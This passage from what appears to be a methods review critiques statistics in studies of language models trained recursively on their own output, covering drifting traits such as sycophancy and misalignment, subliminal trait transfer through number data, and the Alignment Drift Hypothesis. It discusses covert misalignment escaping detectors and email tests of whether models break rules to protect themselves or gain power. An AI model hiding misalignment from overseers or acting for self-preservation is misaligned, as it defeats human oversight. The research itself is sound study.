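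The experiment already has the spread of starting values needed to test for mean reversion. For each model and trait, the researchers looked for the smallest seed sets that took the model's score past 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Starting scores at those five levels have a standard deviation of 27 points. Regressing the final scores on the starting scores would estimate s, the share of the initial differences that survives. The standard error would be about 0.07 with only 20 six-round lineages, assuming a step standard deviation of 3.2.

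Choosing seed sets this way can make a model appear to decay in the first round, because a seeded model that passes its threshold partly through lucky scoring will tend to score lower next time. Scoring fresh answers from the seeded model would give an unbiased baseline.

For Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew only when each round used 30 documents, and held steady or decayed with 50. If the random steps come from sampling, using 50 documents instead of 30 would cut their standard deviation from 3.2 to 2.5 points and the six-round pass rate from 4.3% to about 1.3%. A constant upward push would not disappear with more data. Still, some of the growth reappeared when the researchers changed the batch size and learning rate, so chance alone may not explain those cases.

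The largest rises are too big to come from small random steps. In some supervised runs, hopelessness rose from below 5 to between 83 and 99, while runs with slightly different seed sets fell back to the original level. With a step standard deviation of 3.2, a rise of 80 points in six rounds would be about ten standard deviations for a random walk. The split between runs suggests two stable outcomes, or steps that grow once the trait becomes common. A histogram of final scores would be more informative here than a fitted straight line.

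### Ten replicas of each rising lineage

A run chosen because it rose will tend to look less impressive when repeated. Roe and colleagues repeated their rising supervised runs ten times each with new random seeds. In one version, they kept the original seeded model and redrew only the randomness in later rounds, and in the other, they also retrained the seeded model. The table shows how many replicas passed the 15-point rule.

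| Trait | Same seeded model | Retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes. The other traits together had 7 successes in 110, or 6.4%, close to the 4.4% in the document trials. The original rises in those traits may have been mostly chance.

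All five sycophancy successes came from one setting, where half of the ten replicas grew. If each replica had a 4.4% chance of passing, five or more successes in ten would occur about once in 28,000 attempts, so that seeded model very probably favoured growth. None of the ten replicas in the main lucky setting grew, but a true success rate as high as 26% would still give no successes in ten 5% of the time.

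The near-absence of growth after retraining is better evidence about seeding than about later rounds. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 moved the seeded model from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, and two more examples took it past 80%. Retraining with a new seed often left the model with almost none of the trait, so there was little to pass on to later rounds. A fairer comparison would match the retrained models on their starting scores before running any further rounds.

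Ten lineages are plenty for a t-test on their slopes to find which direction one seeded model drifts, but a claim about sycophancy in general would need several seeded models.

### Continued preference training

Directed growth is much clearer under continued preference training. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Training therefore pushed each new model further from the original, and whatever trait set the two apart grew. On Qwen3-4B, the lucky trait grew in all 15 runs that used 80, 120 or 160 answer pairs per round, with five runs at each size to cover five strengths of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model.

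If the 15 runs were independent and had no directed drift, the chance of all of them rising would be about 1 in 33,000. But runs with the same penalty may share a seeded model, which would leave as few as five independent units. A sign test on five units gives a p-value of 6% even when all five rise. The size of the rises compensates for this weak result, because some runs climbed nearly to the maximum.

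Among the other traits, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely at all. Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. When every round restarted from the original model, growth mostly vanished. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, where the scores rose until the second round and then stopped rising.

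Continuing from the previous weights was not enough by itself to cause growth. A continued version of document training, also on Qwen3-4B, produced none. Continued supervised training on hopelessness gave the same split between runaway growth and collapse as the restarted version. Roe and colleagues still recommend limiting how many preference rounds build on one another, and their comparison supports this.

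The best test for these data is a t-test on the differences in slope between a continued and a restarted lineage from each of several seeded models. It should use only the rounds before the score nears its limit, because saturation flattens the line. Five or six seeded models would probably be enough for rises this large, but misalignment would need more because its increase was so small.

### A preference passed on through numbers

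Language models can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed such a trait for ten rounds. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a liking for owls. Each copy then continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained words, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the rest. That model's number sequences trained the next model, and so on.

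They used 20 prompts, three times each, to ask each model to choose an animal, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. Three lineages passed the trait on. The seeded models mentioned owls in every answer, the first models trained on numbers in 55.6%, and the round 10 models in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

A trend test should leave out the drop from the seeded models to round 1, because only that step replaced owl text with numbers. From round 1 to round 10, the rates in the three lineages fell by 33, 40 and 30 percentage points. The average drop is 34 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 47 and a t-test p-value of 0.7%. On a log scale, the p-value is about 1%. The test can detect the drop with only three lineages, which are usually too few, because the drop is large and very similar in all three.

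The three falls are too few to measure the random steps. Their standard deviation is 5 points, which sampling error in the 60 answers per model could easily explain, and the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 32 points. Vo and colleagues also picked two of the three seeded models because an unusually large share of those models' answers passed the filter. The results therefore describe lineages that pass on plenty of data and do not estimate what a randomly chosen seeded model would do.

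#### Decay to zero or to a floor

Ten rounds are also too few to show where the decline ends. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the pooled rates, one in which the rate falls by 9% of its value each round toward zero, and one in which it approaches a floor of 23%. The floor model had the lower Akaike information criterion, −68.0 against −64.2.

That comparison omits the correction for small samples. Counting the scatter as a parameter, the model without a floor has three parameters and the model with one has four. With ten points, the correction adds 4 to the first and 8 to the second, which turns the floor's lead of 3.8 into a deficit of 0.2. The points are also not independent, since each model was trained on its predecessor's output. The paper presents the floor only as a hypothesis.

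Running more rounds would help more than fitting the same ten another way. At round 20, the curve without a floor predicts owls in about 9% of answers, and the curve with a floor predicts 23%. Extending the three lineages by ten rounds would probably show which curve fits better, especially with more answers per model.

#### The two control lineages

The *extinguished* lineage began with a seeded model that mostly answered in words, so the filter kept only 444 of its 30,000 answers. Its first student mentioned owls about as rarely as the unmodified model. To test whether the small dataset caused this, the researchers trained students on 444 examples from one of the successful seeded models. Owl mentions fell from 37% with the full dataset to 4%. All the seeded models had perfect owl scores, so those scores could not have predicted which lineages would keep the trait.

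The *neutral-parent* lineage started from an unmodified model and used the same number task, filter and training, but ran for only two rounds. The short run matters little for the decline in owl mentions, which moved towards the unmodified model's score of zero. A claim that a trait grew over ten rounds would need controls that also ran for ten rounds.

A score of zero can also be misleading. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the instructions included with every request, the round 10 models never mentioned owls. Their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-trained models, and adding that difference to the original model's activity made it mention owls in 19% of answers. A lineage could therefore seem to lose a trait in one setting but still show it in another. An evaluator should keep the prompts fixed across rounds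 and test more than one setting.

### Separating speed from direction

Two lineages can grow apart while moving in the same direction. If one gains 2 points per round and the other gains 1, the gap between them grows by 5 points over five rounds, although the slower one has only fallen behind. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* distinguishes this kind of delay from a change of direction.

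In each of the experiment's five rounds, eight small open models restart from their base weights and train on a shared pool of 2,100 texts. Every model generates an equal share of the pool in the standard condition. In other conditions, one model, Phi-2, generates up to 90% of it. A frozen text encoder maps each model's output in each round to a point in a high-dimensional space, and joining these points in order gives the model's route.

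To compare conditions, the researchers find the point on a model's standard route nearest to its position in the other condition. This point's place along the route shows whether the model is early or late, and its distance from the model's position shows how far the model has departed from the route. The researchers then subtract the delay and departure measured in a control, which is a second standard run with different seeds. The table gives the delay's share of what remains, with one figure per run.

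| Main contributor to the pool | Delay's share of the extra separation | Rounds behind |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 50% | 54% and 57% | 0.75 and 1.3 |
| Phi-2, 90% | 72% and 64% | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| SmolLM2, 50% | 6% and 11% | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Human text, 50% | 98% | 2.4 |

When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the models mostly followed the usual route more slowly. No share of Phi-2's text brought the others closer to Phi-2 than equal shares did. A third model, Qwen3-1.7B, did not slow the group when it wrote half the pool. Phi-2 probably slowed the group because it changed slowly itself and kept supplying text from an early point on the route.

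Two standard runs provide good evidence that the route has a direction. They shared no sampling seeds but moved each model almost the same way, with an average cosine of 0.993 between their movements, where 1 means identical directions. Independent random walks in many dimensions would be nearly at right angles, with a cosine near 0. Text embeddings vary mainly along a few dimensions, so the cosine expected by chance is probably above 0, but still well below 0.993. The cosine between replicates is a useful test whenever a study tracks many features at once, because it can reveal a shared direction that a plain distance such as SAHOO's index cannot.

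The researchers also found a cause for the fall in common function words such as "the" and "of", which dropped from 211 to 78 per thousand words on the standard route. Two sampling settings penalised repeated words, and function words repeat most. When the researchers removed both penalties, the rate started at 302 and rose in each of the next four rounds. This reversal is stronger evidence about the cause than any trend test could provide.

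The effect of Phi-2's share is less certain because each condition had at most two runs. A t-test on the two delays at 90% gives a p-value of about 2%, but the delays are not independent because both calculations use the same two standard runs. At 50%, the p-value is 16%. Five independent groups per condition would allow a proper comparison of delays. Five rounds seem long enough to detect a movement this steady, but too short to show where it ends. The standard run that continued to round 10 added 83 units of distance in the first five rounds and only 15 in the next five.

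### What the human data contribute

Most real training data will mix human and model writing. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) varied the human part. They ran restarted chains of 20 rounds on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each round, they trained a model on a sample from a pool of text, then added new model output and usually new human text to the pool.

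On one set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added text came from models. Both fell further as that share grew, until the decline levelled off at a share of about one half. They fell much less on other datasets, so an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about the same training loop by choosing different human data.

To find out why, the researchers divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each cluster, one with a model share of one eighth and the other with one quarter. For each of the 1,600 chains, they compared the final quality and diversity with the values after the first fine-tuning. Across all the data, clusters with a more varied vocabulary lost more quality and diversity, while higher-quality clusters lost less.

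This analysis correctly uses one number per chain for each outcome instead of treating every generated text as an observation. It has more than enough chains to estimate average effects. The pooled regression should still include a random effect for the cluster, because two chains from one cluster share its peculiarities. The base model for each round was drawn at random from four small models, so a chain's final score partly depends on which model came last. Averaging the last few rounds would reduce that noise.

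In a further experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained chains on all three kinds of text together. They tested 18 properties of the human data against six outcomes, or 108 combinations, and 21 were significant. Only three of the 21 linked one kind of text to another, such as the diversity of tweets to the quality of Wikipedia paragraphs. Since 72 of the 108 combinations were between different kinds of text, chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the 5% level. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the different kinds of text influenced one another.

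#### Political lean and a single attractor

The last experiment used tweets by US senators in five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Strongly partisan data became more moderate over the rounds. Moderately left-wing data moved further left, and moderately right-wing data crossed to the left. Kovač and colleagues call these three regimes reduction, amplification and reversal of bias.

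Mean reversion to one slightly left-wing level would produce all three. Suppose −1 is the far left, +1 is the far right, the fixed level is −0.2, and each chain ends at half its initial distance from that level. A chain that starts at −1 ends at −0.6, and one that starts at +1 ends at +0.4, so both become more moderate. A chain that starts at −0.1 moves left to −0.15, and one that starts at +0.1 ends at −0.05. An evaluator who ran only the moderately left-wing data could easily mistake the reversion for a steady leftward push.

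Regressing final values on starting values suits this question well. Five mixtures with five seeds each give 25 chains, which should be enough to show whether the lines converge. But if new human tweets enter in every round, they keep shifting the chain towards their own lean, so the starting lean would still affect the outcome even if the models retained nothing from early rounds. Runs without new human data would separate the effect of the new tweets from the effect of what the models retain.

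### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Random changes might also add up to a harmful trend. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, call this the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures.

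In this argument, alignment is like the heat in a warm pot. It is a very specific arrangement, and random changes tend to replace specific arrangements with more common ones. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but some will go undetected and remain. Clymer and colleagues object that hidden misalignment is also very specific. The argument therefore depends on three further claims: there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than aligned, training can move a model from one to the other without a loss of performance, and long training tends to end in the more common of the two.

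In the basic model's terms, changes to the weights could be undirected while the alignment score has a negative mean step. Similarly, the fitted variance in the section on random steps has no average change on one scale but declines steadily on another. Researchers could test the hypothesis with lineages from different starting points. If misaligned states are so much more common, aligned and misaligned starting models should both end up misaligned after long continued training.

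A simulation by Clymer and colleagues suggests that the decline could be slow. Each of 10,000 simulated agents had its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers removed the misaligned agents they could detect and replaced them with aligned ones that resembled the remaining population. Agents that were quick to become misaligned disappeared first, so the aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. It fell about as much from step 10 to step 100 as from step 1 to step 10. A test that assumes a constant mean step would probably miss the later decline, so the regression should use the logarithm of the round number.

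In their small experiment, they trained Llama-3-70B-instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that selects neither for nor against alignment. They then used email scenarios to test whether the model would break rules to protect itself or gain power. Its behaviour hardly changed. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell. They call the results mixed and inconclusive.

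A rise followed by a fall does not fit a constant mean step, but it could come from an undirected walk, mean reversion or measurement noise. The post mentions no replicate runs and no repeated scoring of an unchanged model, so nobody can tell these explanations apart. The experiment also followed the models through ordinary fine-tuning, not repeated rounds of training on their own output. To test the hypothesis, an evaluator would need to run a t-test on the slopes of at least eight independent lineages of continued training on neutral data. Restarted lineages would be unsuitable because each restart would discard the accumulated changes to the weights.

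Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for current language models. Most of the known misbehaviour in these models resembles characters in the training text or conduct that training rewarded, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training for honesty or harmlessness, still reasoned in mostly benign ways. They add that hiding misalignment from detectors may damage a model's abilities, and that developers might improve their detectors faster than new misalignment appears. They wrote this in November 2025, before Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that benign data can push a model in a harmful direction. But that push came from a specific training target, while the hypothesis is about random changes that accumulate.
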